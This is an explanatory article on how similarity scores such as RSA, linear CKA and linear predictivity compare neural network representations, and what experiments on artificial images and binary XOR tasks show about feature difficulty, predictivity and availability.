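# Representational similarity as evidence that independently trained neural networks learn the same features

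## Features, representations and how similarity scores are computed

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of layers. A layer is a row of simple units called neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. Training adjusts the weights, which start out random, until the outputs are right for a large set of examples. Two networks of the same kind, trained on the same examples but from different random weights, will end up with different weights and, usually, about the same accuracy. Did they learn the same features of the input, or did they reach the right answers using different features?

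Researchers usually test whether two networks learned the same features by comparing their activations. They give both networks the same inputs, record the activations in one layer of each, and compute a similarity score, which is a single number for how alike the two sets of activations are. Many researchers then treat a high score as evidence that the networks learned the same features. This inference matters because, if separately trained networks do learn the same features, what someone discovers by analyzing one network probably holds for others too. Neuroscientists use the same scores to compare networks with brain recordings, and they face the same question about what a high score means.

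"Independently trained" usually means that the networks come from separate training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Some comparisons also vary the architecture or the training data.

### What the terms mean

Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) define a feature as an abstract, task-relevant property of an input, given by some function of that input. Examples include whether a sentence contains the phrase "to be or not to be" and the XOR of two input bits, which is true when exactly one of the bits is 1. Under this definition, a feature exists whether or not any network computes it, so "the same feature" has a clear meaning even for two networks with entirely different internals. Other researchers use the word for a neuron,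 or for whatever pattern makes a neuron respond. Under that usage, two networks can have "different features" merely because they divide the same information among their neurons differently.

Lampinen and colleagues use "representation" to mean the pattern of activations that an input produces across the neurons in some part of a network, typically one layer. The patterns for many inputs form a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. All the scores below are computed from two such tables.

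A computation is the network's mapping from inputs to outputs, described in terms of features. If a vision network correctly outputs the shape and color of objects, including in images held back from training, then it computes shape and color. The test needs held-back images because a network could get the training images right by memorizing them. Two features can play the same role in a computation even if one is much harder to compute. In the paper's example, a network has separate outputs for whether a sentence contains the word "cake" and whether it is grammatical. Each feature determines one output, but grammaticality takes far more work to compute.

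Two common ways to connect a feature with a representation run in opposite directions. The first, decodability, starts from the activations and predicts the feature. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) freeze a network, train a single linear layer to predict a feature's value from the activations, and measure how often the prediction is right. The feature can be one the network was not trained to report. They decoded shape, texture and color well above chance even from untrained image networks with random weights, so decodability alone does not show that a network uses a feature or that training put it there.

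Variance explained starts from the feature. With $f(I_i)$ for the feature's value on input $i$, and $\phi(I_i)$ for the activations on that input after subtracting each neuron's average, Lampinen and colleagues fit the linear map $W$ that best predicts activations from the feature value, and compute

$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \phi(I_i) - W f(I_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \phi(I_i)\rVert^2}.$$

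They fit $W$ on one set of inputs and evaluate the formula on another. The result is the share of the layer's total variance that can be predicted from that feature's value alone. This share can be close to zero even when decodability is 100%, for example when a feature changes one neuron by a small but perfectly reliable amount.

### Behavior, activations and features

People who say that two networks "learned the same thing" may mean that the networks give the same outputs, have similar activations, or compute the same features. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

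Two networks can behave the same way while relying on different features. If every square in a set of training pictures is red and every circle is blue, one network may learn to tell the pictures apart by shape and another by color. Both label every training picture correctly, and their outputs will match on test pictures that follow the same pattern but differ on a blue square. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of methods for comparing networks, that two networks may agree on a set of inputs only because those inputs are easy to classify, and may disagree on inputs unlike the training data.

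Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the final classification layer. But networks with the same outputs may have quite different representations. The exception for the final layer applies more broadly in practice, because researchers rarely compare every layer, and the layers after the one they compare can turn similar activations into different outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows mathematically that, in networks with two linear layers, similar representations and similar function can each occur without the other.

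When people interpret a similarity score, they infer from similar activations that the networks have learned the same features. Testing this inference requires knowing which features each network computes, and nobody has a complete list for a network trained on photographs or text.

### Why not compare neurons one by one

The most direct approach is to look for the same neurons in both networks. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried this early on in *Convergent Learning*. They used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, to train four copies of a network modeled on AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep networks popular in 2012. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84% on the validation images.

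The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change what the network computes. Neuron 17 in one network therefore need not correspond to neuron 17 in another. To find matching neurons, Li and colleagues computed the correlation, over the whole validation set, between each neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another. They then paired neurons in two ways. One method matched each neuron with the neuron it correlated with most strongly, even if several neurons shared a partner. The other found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

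Some neurons had counterparts with correlations close to 1, while others had no close counterpart. In the first layer, 17% of the neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The researchers concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only in some runs. When they repeated the pairing with mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relations, the results were much the same.

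Unmatched neurons are harder to interpret. The second network may lack the feature, or it may spread the same information over several neurons. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might devote six neurons to faces and another five, in which case a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. They looked for such cases by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of as few neurons as possible in the other network. This worked quite well in the first two layers, where predictions used an average of 4.7 and 2.5 neurons respectively. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of neurons, and they could not explain why. So the 92% is an upper limit on how much the fourth layers differ in content, and the true difference is probably well below it.

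Neuron matching can understate how similar two representations are. Suppose network A has two neurons whose activations, $a$ and $b$, are independent and have equal variance, and network B has two neurons with activations $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Every neuron in A correlates at 0.71 or −0.71 with every neuron in B, so no pairing does better than 0.71. Yet the two representations contain the same information in the same geometric arrangement. If each input is plotted as a point, with one axis per neuron, B's plot is A's plot after a rotation and a reflection.

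### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had met a harder version of the same obstacle, since nobody knows which artificial neuron should correspond to which spot in a brain scan. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a way around it in *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA). RSA measures how similar the activation patterns for different inputs are within each system, then compares those similarities between systems, so it never has to compare one system's activation patterns directly with another's.

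The procedure has three steps.

1. Give both networks the same $n$ inputs and record the activations in the chosen layer of each.
2. For each network separately, compute the distance between the activation patterns for every pair of inputs, and enter the distances in an $n \times n$ table. A common choice is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns across neurons.
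3. Take the entries on one side of the diagonal in each table (the tables are symmetric, so the other side is a duplicate) and compute the correlation between the two lists.

With 512 inputs, each list has 130,816 distances. The rows and columns of the tables stand for inputs, so it doesn't matter that one network has 64 neurons in the layer and the other has 4,096, or how the neurons are ordered.

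*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) says the table shows "which distinctions between stimuli the population code honors". If a layer responds almost identically to two photographs of the same dog and very differently to a photograph of a car, the table has a small number for the two dog photographs and large numbers for each dog photograph paired with the car. If a second network's responses to the same inputs differ in the same proportions, its table will be similar and the RSA score will be high. The table gives more detail than a test of whether categories can be decoded. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw ten hypothetical arrangements of items from two categories. The categories can be told apart in eight of them, although those eight look nothing like each other. In one, the items of a category collapse to a single point, while in another they are spread out along a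 line.

RSA is a family of scores, because researchers choose both the distance in step 2 and the comparison in step 3. The 2008 paper used correlation distances and compared the tables with a rank correlation. Hermann and Lampinen also used correlation distances, but compared the tables with an ordinary Pearson correlation. So an RSA score of 0.6 in one paper may not mean the same as 0.6 in another.

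### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) existed in machine learning before anyone used it to compare networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) popularized it for that purpose. CKA is similar to RSA, but uses inner products instead of distances.

Let $X$ be the table of activations from the first network, with $n$ rows for the inputs and $p_1$ columns for the neurons, and let $Y$ be the table from the second network, with the same $n$ rows and $p_2$ columns. First center both tables, that is, subtract from each column its average, so that every neuron's mean activation is zero. The inner product of two rows of $X$ (multiply them entry by entry and add up) is large and positive when the first network responds to the two inputs in the same way, and negative when it responds in opposite ways. The table $XX^{\mathsf T}$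 holds these products for all pairs of inputs, and $YY^{\mathsf T}$ does the same for the second network. To compare them, multiply matching entries and add everything up. This sum turns out to equal $\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Dividing by the same kind of quantity for each network on its own gives

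$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}.$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. Its numerator measures how well the two tables of inner products agree. Up to a constant factor, it is also the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. Because the sum includes every pair, neurons don't have to be matched between the networks. "Linear" means that the score uses the plain inner product. Other versions use a nonlinear measure of similarity instead, and Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments.

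RSA gives the same number as linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centers the distance tables and compares them by cosine similarity. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) points out that the squared Euclidean distance between two inputs $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$, where $K$ is the table of inner products. Centering makes every row and column of the distance table sum to zero. This removes $K_{ii}$, which is constant along a row, and $K_{jj}$, which is constant along a column, leaving −2 times the centered table of inner products. The factor −2 cancels when the tables are normalized for the cosine comparison. Leaving out the centering can change the score considerably. Williams gives an example with three inputs and two neurons in which CKA is 0 but the uncentered version is about 1/3, the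 lowest value it can take for any three points in a plane.

To test linear CKA, their similarity score, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The networks were identical except for their random starting weights, so each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several scores based on canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method that was then the usual choice. On Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, all the scores did reasonably well and differed little.

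This result did much to establish CKA, and it is good evidence that the score detects something systematic that separately trained networks share. But the test only compares similarity rankings. A layer passes if it is more similar to its counterpart than to the other layers, which can happen even if the two share only a few features and differ in the rest.

### Linear predictivity

The third score in wide use asks how well one network's activations predict the other's. For each neuron in $X$, fit the weighted sum of neurons in $Y$ that comes closest to it. Then compute the share of the total variance in $X$ that the fit accounts for:

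$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

The matrix $B$ holds the fitted weights. Unlike RSA and CKA, the score depends on which network is used to predict the other. A network that computes shape and color may predict one that computes only shape very well, but the shape-only network will predict it poorly. The method also needs many inputs. A regression with as many independent predictors as data points fits any data perfectly, and layers often have thousands of neurons, so the score means little unless the researcher tests the fitted weights on inputs not used in the fit.

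### Which differences leave the scores unchanged

Every similarity score is unaffected by some differences between networks. The table shows how transforming one network's activations affects each score.

| Change to the activations | RSA (Euclidean distance) | RSA (correlation distance) | Linear CKA | Linear predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
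| Rotating the activation space | no effect | can change the score | no effect | no effect |
| Multiplying every activation by one positive number | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Other invertible linear maps | can change the score | can change the score | can change the score | no effect for the predicting network, can change the score for the predicted one |

The second column is a little surprising, since people often describe RSA as unaffected by rotation. That is true with Euclidean distances, because a rotation doesn't change the distances between points. But a correlation between two patterns first subtracts each pattern's average over the neurons, and that average depends on the choice of axes.

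Nobody disputes that reordering should be irrelevant, but there is disagreement over the last row. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions in the activation space and shrink others, as long as it shrinks none to zero. Kornblith and colleagues credit Raghu and colleagues (2017) with the argument that a good score should not change under any such map, because the next layer can undo it. If one multiplies a layer's activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, the two changes cancel and the network's output stays the same.

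Kornblith and colleagues reply with a mathematical argument and an empirical one. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, and the activation patterns are linearly independent, some invertible map will turn any representation of those inputs into any other. A score unaffected by all such maps must then give every pair of networks the same value, which makes it useless. Their empirical argument is that stretching matters in practice. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns faster along directions in which its inputs vary a lot, and those directions tend to be similar across separately trained networks. They settled on a score that is unaffected by rotation and overall scale but sensitive to other invertible maps. The mathematical argument seems decisive for wide layers and small test sets. With enough inputs, the choice of score depends more on what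 one wants to know, and someone interested only in which information is available to the next layer might reasonably side with Raghu.

### A single binary feature

A simple example has four inputs and one binary feature, which is true for the first two inputs and false for the other two. Its centered values are $z = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. Network A has two neurons and stores the feature along the direction $u = (1, 0)$, so its activations are $u$ for the first two inputs and $-u$ for the others. Network B has three neurons and stores the same feature along $v = (2, 2, 1)$. Neither network's activations vary in any other way.

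Then $X = zu^{\mathsf T}$ and $Y = zv^{\mathsf T}$, and since the squares of the entries of $z$ add up to 4,

$$\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2 = 16\,\lVert u\rVert^2\lVert v\rVert^2 = 144, \qquad \lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F = 4\,\lVert u\rVert^2 = 4, \qquad \lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F = 4\,\lVert v\rVert^2 = 36.$$

The CKA is 144 divided by 4 × 36, which is 1. The lengths of $u$ and $v$ cancel and their directions do not affect the result, so the CKA would be 1 for any choice of $u$ and $v$ and any number of neurons. The squared distance between two inputs in network A is 0 if they share the feature's value and 4 if they do not; in network B it is 0 or 36. The two tables of distances are proportional, so their correlation is also 1. Each network's activations also predict the other's perfectly.

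Now suppose network B stores a different feature that is true for the first and third inputs, so its values are $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. The two features are uncorrelated over the four inputs, so $Y^{\mathsf T}X$, the CKA and the linear predictivity are all zero. The RSA score is −0.5, an artifact of using so few inputs. With $n$ inputs and the four combinations of feature values equally common, the score is $-1/(n-2)$, or about −0.002 for 512 inputs.

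In this small example, the scores are 1 when the networks store the same feature and approximately 0 when they store unrelated ones, as users of the scores hope. Real layers carry many features, so the score has to combine agreement on some with disagreement on others.

### How the scores combine many directions

For linear CKA the rule for combining them is explicit. Any centered table of activations splits into perpendicular directions, its principal components, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let $s_i$ be the amount of variation along the $i$-th direction in the first network and $t_j$ the amount along the $j$-th direction in the second. Let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation, over all the inputs, between their positions along the one direction and their positions along the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that the score is then equal to

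$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} s_i t_j r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)\left(\sum_j t_j^2\right)}}.$$

The squared correlation measures how similarly two directions, one from each network, sort the inputs. The factors $s_i$ and $t_j$ weight this agreement in proportion to the variation along both directions. RSA also gives more weight to directions along which the inputs differ widely, because these contribute most to the distances. Linear predictivity weights directions by their variance in the predicted network only. A low-variance direction in the predicting network is as useful as a high-variance one, at least when there is no noise.

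Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA's weighting deliberately. They observed that networks from different random starts have similar large principal components, and they objected to scores that give the same value whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones. The agreement between their CIFAR-10 networks was mostly in the largest components. In the layer just before the output, which has 64 neurons, the networks shared a space of about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, note that many common analyses, including RSA and regression, treat variance as a proxy for a signal's importance. Kornblith and colleagues called measuring similarity an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should measure, and they left open whether another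 weighting would be better.

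## Visual tasks: harder features give less consistent representations

Comparing networks that had to learn a known feature can show what affects a similarity score. Hermann and Lampinen trained each network to identify a single feature in artificial images. They then measured how similar two networks were when both had learned the same feature, when they had learned different features, and when neither had been trained.

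### The images and the networks

Each image in Hermann and Lampinen's first set, Trifeature, shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colors. They rotated the shape by up to 45 degrees either way, placed it at a random position in a larger frame, and filled it with a color and a separately rotated texture. A ten-by-ten-pixel patch is enough to tell the textures apart, while the shapes are up to 128 pixels wide. The full set has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 images. Researchers still use it as a benchmark. *SynCo* (2026), for example, pairs the images to study how networks combine two inputs.

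The second set consists of Navon figures, which are large letters built out of small copies of another letter, such as a big H made of little S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Every pairing of two different letters appears in five positions, which gives 3,250 images.

Hermann and Lampinen used two architectures, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50, which has extra connections that skip layers. They trained each network to classify images by one target feature while the other features varied independently of it. A Trifeature training set had 3,430 images with seven values of each feature, and the validation images included values of the non-target features that the network had not seen. For example, a network trained on color had to recognize red on shapes missing from its training set.

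### Which features are hard

Hermann and Lampinen gauged each feature's difficulty by how easily it could be decoded from the upper layers of an untrained network. On Trifeature images, color was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture, in ResNet-50 and in all three AlexNet layers they examined. Color could be decoded perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (the last layer that still scans the image patch by patch). On Navon images, shape and texture could each be decoded with over 60% accuracy from that AlexNet layer and about 25% from ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

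Training then made the target feature more decodable than in the untrained network, unless decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other features became less decodable but stayed above chance. A network trained on shape therefore still carries some information about color and texture, though less than before training.

The order of decodability in untrained networks also predicted which feature networks favored when either one was enough to get the label right. In one experiment, Hermann and Lampinen matched the values of two features perfectly, as if every triangle were red and every red object a triangle. When shape and color were matched, color was almost perfectly decodable after training, while shape was less decodable than in an untrained network in two of the three AlexNet layers. When shape and texture were matched, the networks favored shape. Both architectures had the same preferences,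 which is some evidence that separately trained networks learn the same features, at least when one feature is easier.

Partial correlations between features had less effect than one might expect. Hermann and Lampinen kept the target feature perfectly predictive and varied how often a second feature matched it, from 10% of images (no correlation) to 90%. The second feature was suppressed by roughly the same amount over most of this range and was slightly enhanced only at 90%.

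### The similarity scores

For the RSA comparison, Hermann and Lampinen used ten Trifeature images of each combination, 10,000 in all, so each table had almost 50 million distinct distances. They did five runs per condition.

| Pair of networks | Mean RSA score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 | 0.394 to 0.420 |
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.615 to 0.632 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 | 0.542 to 0.702 |

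Networks trained on the same feature had much more similar representations than networks trained on different features. The feature also affected similarity far more than the architecture or layer did. So RSA detects something about which feature a network has learned, even across two quite different architectures.

But the similarity score depends on which feature the networks share. Two texture networks scored 0.216 lower than two shape networks, a gap much wider than either interval, and Navon images gave the same pattern. Both networks in each pair had learned to report the same feature, though the scores alone could suggest that the texture networks had learned partly different ones. Hermann and Lampinen suspect that harder features can be computed in more ways, and they found a similar drop in experiments with binary inputs.

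### Untrained networks as a baseline

Two untrained networks, which have learned nothing, scored about as high in similarity as two networks trained on shape and well above two trained on texture. Networks trained on one feature were also more similar to untrained networks than to networks trained on another feature.

The decoding results suggest a reason for the second finding. An untrained network carries some information about all three features. Training on color or shape strengthens information about that feature and weakens information about the other two. Two networks trained on different features move away from a similar starting point in different directions, so each may well end up closer to the starting point than to the other. A NeurIPS reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper thought this predictable. The reviewer noted that untrained networks were most similar to color networks,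 and argued that a network learning such an easy feature doesn't have to change much.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the resemblance between untrained networks to their inputs. Two nearly identical pictures tend to produce nearly identical activations in any network, even one with random weights, so the tables of distances agree to some extent before training begins. When the paper adjusted CKA for the similarity between the inputs, the score for two random ResNets fell well below the score for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

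A raw score of 0.62 is therefore hard to interpret by itself, because in this experiment it could come from two networks that had both learned shape or from two untrained networks. Subtracting the untrained score doesn't solve the problem, because it would give the texture networks a score of about −0.21 even though they had learned the same feature. A more useful comparison for the texture networks is with pairs trained on different features, which scored even lower.

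Networks trained on different datasets can be much more similar to each other than to untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues found this in the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. This is compatible with Hermann and Lampinen's result. Both CIFAR tasks involve recognizing objects in small photographs, so the same early features are probably useful for both, whereas a Trifeature network gains nothing from the features that another task requires. Hermann and Lampinen also looked only at upper layers, and the later layers in Kornblith and colleagues' networks did not become similar across datasets.

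The training method may also matter. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, followed individual networks through up to 4,000 passes over the training data. In convolutional networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, the first layer eventually became more similar to its random starting state than to its state at the best point earlier in training. This did not happen with plain stochastic gradient descent or in vision transformers. Hermann and Lampinen also trained convolutional networks with Adam, but for only 90 passes, and they did not examine the first layer.

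### How independent the runs were

The five runs used different splits of the data, and they may also have differed in their initial weights. Hermann and Lampinen write that they "fixed weight initializations across experiments", which could mean that every run of an architecture started from the same random weights, or only that they always drew the weights in the same way.

It is unclear which reading is correct. The untrained score of 0.619 seems to rule out the first, since two copies of one untrained network would score 1. However, the averages appear to include comparisons between different layers and between the two architectures, which would score below 1 even if all the runs had the same starting weights. The interval for untrained pairs is also about six times as wide as the one for texture pairs, as one might expect if there were only a few distinct untrained networks to compare.

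If the starting weights were the same, the runs were less independent than "different random seeds" usually implies, but this may matter less than it seems. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. In the last layer, two networks shared on average 44% of the variance in their distances, a correlation of about 0.66. Networks with the same starting weights but separate training images differed about as much.

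Each Trifeature split used seven of the ten values of every feature, so any two splits shared at least four values of each feature. If the starting weights were also the same, 0.624 may be too high an estimate for fully independent shape networks. The gap between shape and texture is more reliable because both tasks had the same design.

### Whether the texture networks had learned less

Lower agreement might also mean that the texture networks had not finished learning. Hermann and Lampinen kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy, but they did not match the tasks for accuracy. They report that the target feature was highly decodable from every layer they examined, so the texture networks had clearly learned a good deal about texture. It is less certain that they had learned it as well as the shape networks had learned shape. One reviewer worried that a few thousand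 images were too few for networks of this size.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the same two architectures on Navon figures. Both learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less time to learn shape than texture. These results are a reason not to assume equal accuracy on the two tasks.

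But incomplete learning doesn't necessarily make representations less similar. Mehrer and colleagues also measured similarity throughout training, and found that it was highest after the first pass through the data and fell as the networks improved. Across training, accuracy and similarity had a correlation of −0.91. The Trifeature scores fit this pattern, with untrained pairs scoring 0.619 and trained texture pairs 0.408. A texture network that had learned less would presumably have stayed closer to the untrained score. Incomplete learning is therefore a less likely explanation for the gap, but still a possible one, because Mehrer and colleagues compared stages of learning a single task, and networks that never fully master a task might each fail differently.

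### Whether difficulty explains the gap

With only three visual features, it is hard to attribute the lower score to difficulty, because texture also differs from shape in other ways. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that texture depends on finer detail than shape, while color would remain visible in a blurred image, and suggested adding a condition in which two features were equally easy. A third opposed publication because the design did not control for difficulty, which in that reviewer's view made all the results predictable. The conference's summary of the Hermann and Lampinen reviews recommended the paper but listed two unresolved concerns: the lack of control for difficulty and whether the results carry over to real images.

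The criticism is fair about the cause of the gap. It is a weaker objection to the finding that networks trained to report the same feature can have quite different scores depending on the feature, because that holds whether texture is harder or just finer-grained.

Texture is not always the harder feature. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture, so they often label a knife with an elephant's skin as an elephant. When Hermann and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on such images, it named the shape in only 19.5% of the cases where it correctly named either the shape or the texture. Training on central crops of the photographs instead of random ones raised this to 28.4%. Because the same architectures readily learned shape from Navon figures, Hermann and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture comes mainly from the training data.

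The order of difficulty can change even among artificial images. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report color, shape and texture together on a new set of images, color was again the easiest, but shape was the slowest to learn. They measured difficulty by learning speed rather than by how well each feature could be decoded from an untrained network, which may account for some of the change. Binary inputs allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter can choose one feature that a single linear layer can compute and another that requires a nonlinear step.

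## Binary tasks: how predictivity decides which feature is learned

Hermann and Lampinen's second toy task replaces the images with strings of 32 bits. The experimenter can set each feature's difficulty and its predictivity, the probability that the feature's value agrees with the training label.

### The task

The first 16 bits carry an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other 16 carry a hard feature, the XOR of two of those bits, and the remaining 14 are irrelevant. Neither of the two bits is informative by itself, because the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of either one. A linear layer adds up a separate contribution from each bit, so it cannot compute the XOR, and the network needs a hidden layer.

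To make an example, Hermann and Lampinen first chose the label. For each half of the string, they then set the feature to match the label with a probability equal to the feature's predictivity, and otherwise to the opposite value, and drew 16 random bits that gave the feature that value. They fixed the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's from 0.5, where it is useless, to 1.0, where it is always right.

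Suppose the easy feature has a predictivity of 0.8. Because the flips for the two halves are independent, both features are right on 72% of examples, only the hard one on 18%, only the easy one on 8%, and neither on 2%. When they disagree, the hard feature is right more than twice as often, so the best rule is to always follow the hard feature. That rule labels 90% of new examples correctly, while following the easy feature gets 80%.

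The networks had four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 neurons, and a single output. Each had about 53,000 weights but was trained on only 256 examples. Hermann and Lampinen trained five networks per condition. To find out which feature a network relied on, they tested it on strings in which the other feature was uninformative.

### The switch to the easier feature

When the easy feature had low predictivity, the networks relied on the hard one. They shifted toward the easy feature as its predictivity rose, and at 0.8 they already preferred it, although the hard feature was still right more often. Hermann and Lampinen show the accuracies only in a graph, with straight lines fitted through the points, so the exact predictivity at which the preference switched is uncertain.

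They also tried to decode both features from the last hidden layer. The easy feature was fairly decodable even when it was useless for predicting the label, but the hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network was using it. A linear decoder might have missed the hard feature, so they also trained decoders with a hidden layer on 2,048 examples. These did only slightly better, and their accuracy also fell sharply as the easy feature became more predictive.

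A decoder could still recover a single input bit from either half with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature in that half was uninformative. That accuracy is too low to reconstruct the feature well. If a decoder recovers each of the two XOR bits with 80% accuracy, and its errors are independent, it gets the XOR right when both guesses are right or both are wrong, which is 64% + 4% = 68% of the time.

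Before any training, the easy feature was already decodable with about 75% accuracy, while the hard feature was not decodable. Hermann and Lampinen tracked networks trained with an easy predictivity of 0.65, low enough that the networks eventually relied more on the hard feature. The networks learned the easy feature first. Their reliance on it declined as they learned the hard one, but not to chance, and at the end of training they still used the hard feature less than 80% of the time.

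### Why a less reliable feature can win

A network learns from its errors, and an example that it already labels correctly and confidently has little effect on the weights. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, worked out what this implies for a similar task, in which the hard feature always gives the right label and an easier one has predictivity $p$. A network that makes the best use of the easy feature assigns probability $p$ to the label that the feature indicates. Its error is then $1-p$ on the fraction $p$ of examples where the feature is right, and $p$ on the fraction $1-p$ where it is wrong. The average is $2p(1-p)$, compared with ½ for a network that has learned nothing. The push toward learning the hard feature therefore shrinks by a factor of

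$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{1/2} = 4p(1-p).$$

This factor is 0.96 at a predictivity of 0.6, 0.64 at 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9 and zero at 1.0. The same calculation applies to Hermann and Lampinen's task, because the errors of its two features are independent.

But a weaker training signal only slows learning. When Qiu and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on unlimited fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the hard feature perfectly, even when the easy feature's predictivity was 0.99. Hermann and Lampinen's networks had 256 examples. At a predictivity of 0.8, the easy feature is wrong on about 51 of them, and a network with 53,000 weights can memorize those. After that, hardly any error remains from which to learn the XOR. This is probably why the networks learned the less predictive feature, and it fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that slower learning of the hard feature led to worse performance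 when data were limited.

A more recent experiment, in Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026), also suggests that the amount of data matters. Paren trained networks on pairs of parity features, which generalize XOR and depend on whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of bits is odd. One feature used an 8-bit string and had a predictivity of 0.85. The other varied from 6 to 12 bits and from 0.5 to 1.0 in predictivity. With 80,000 or more training examples, both ordinary feedforward networks and Transformers learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. None of the features was linear, so the result doesn't show what happens when a linear feature competes with a parity feature at that scale. Still, it gives reason to doubt that the switch at 0.8 is a general property of neural networks.

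### Availability

Being linear rather than an XOR is only one way a feature can be easier than another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the broader term "availability" for whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity alone would justify.

Hermann and colleagues' main experiments varied the strength of a feature's signal. Each example had two hidden numbers, and the sign of each matched the label with a chosen probability, called its predictivity. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two resulting vectors to form the input. Both features are linear, so neither is harder to compute than the other. The "core" feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the "shortcut" feature had a predictivity of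 at most 0.9 but at least as much amplification. Because the two numbers were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so the researchers measured how much more the networks relied on it than that classifier did.

When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear neurons. In a variant closer to the XOR task, Hermann and colleagues passed the core feature through several random nonlinear layers, and the networks relied more on the feature that had passed through fewer layers. Size can also make a feature more available. A ResNet-18 was trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors both indicated the label. It relied too heavily on the shape that covered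 four times as many pixels, even when that shape's color predicted the label less reliably.

They also derived the trade-off mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, using several simplifying approximations. In this analysis, linear networks have no availability bias. Networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the amplification and $\mu$ is the feature's average distance from zero within a class, in standard deviations. Predictivities of 0.8 and 0.9 correspond to $\mu$ values of 0.84 and 1.28. The formula therefore implies that the less predictive feature outweighs the other if its amplification is more than about 1.5 times as large, though a real network may not switch at exactly that ratio.

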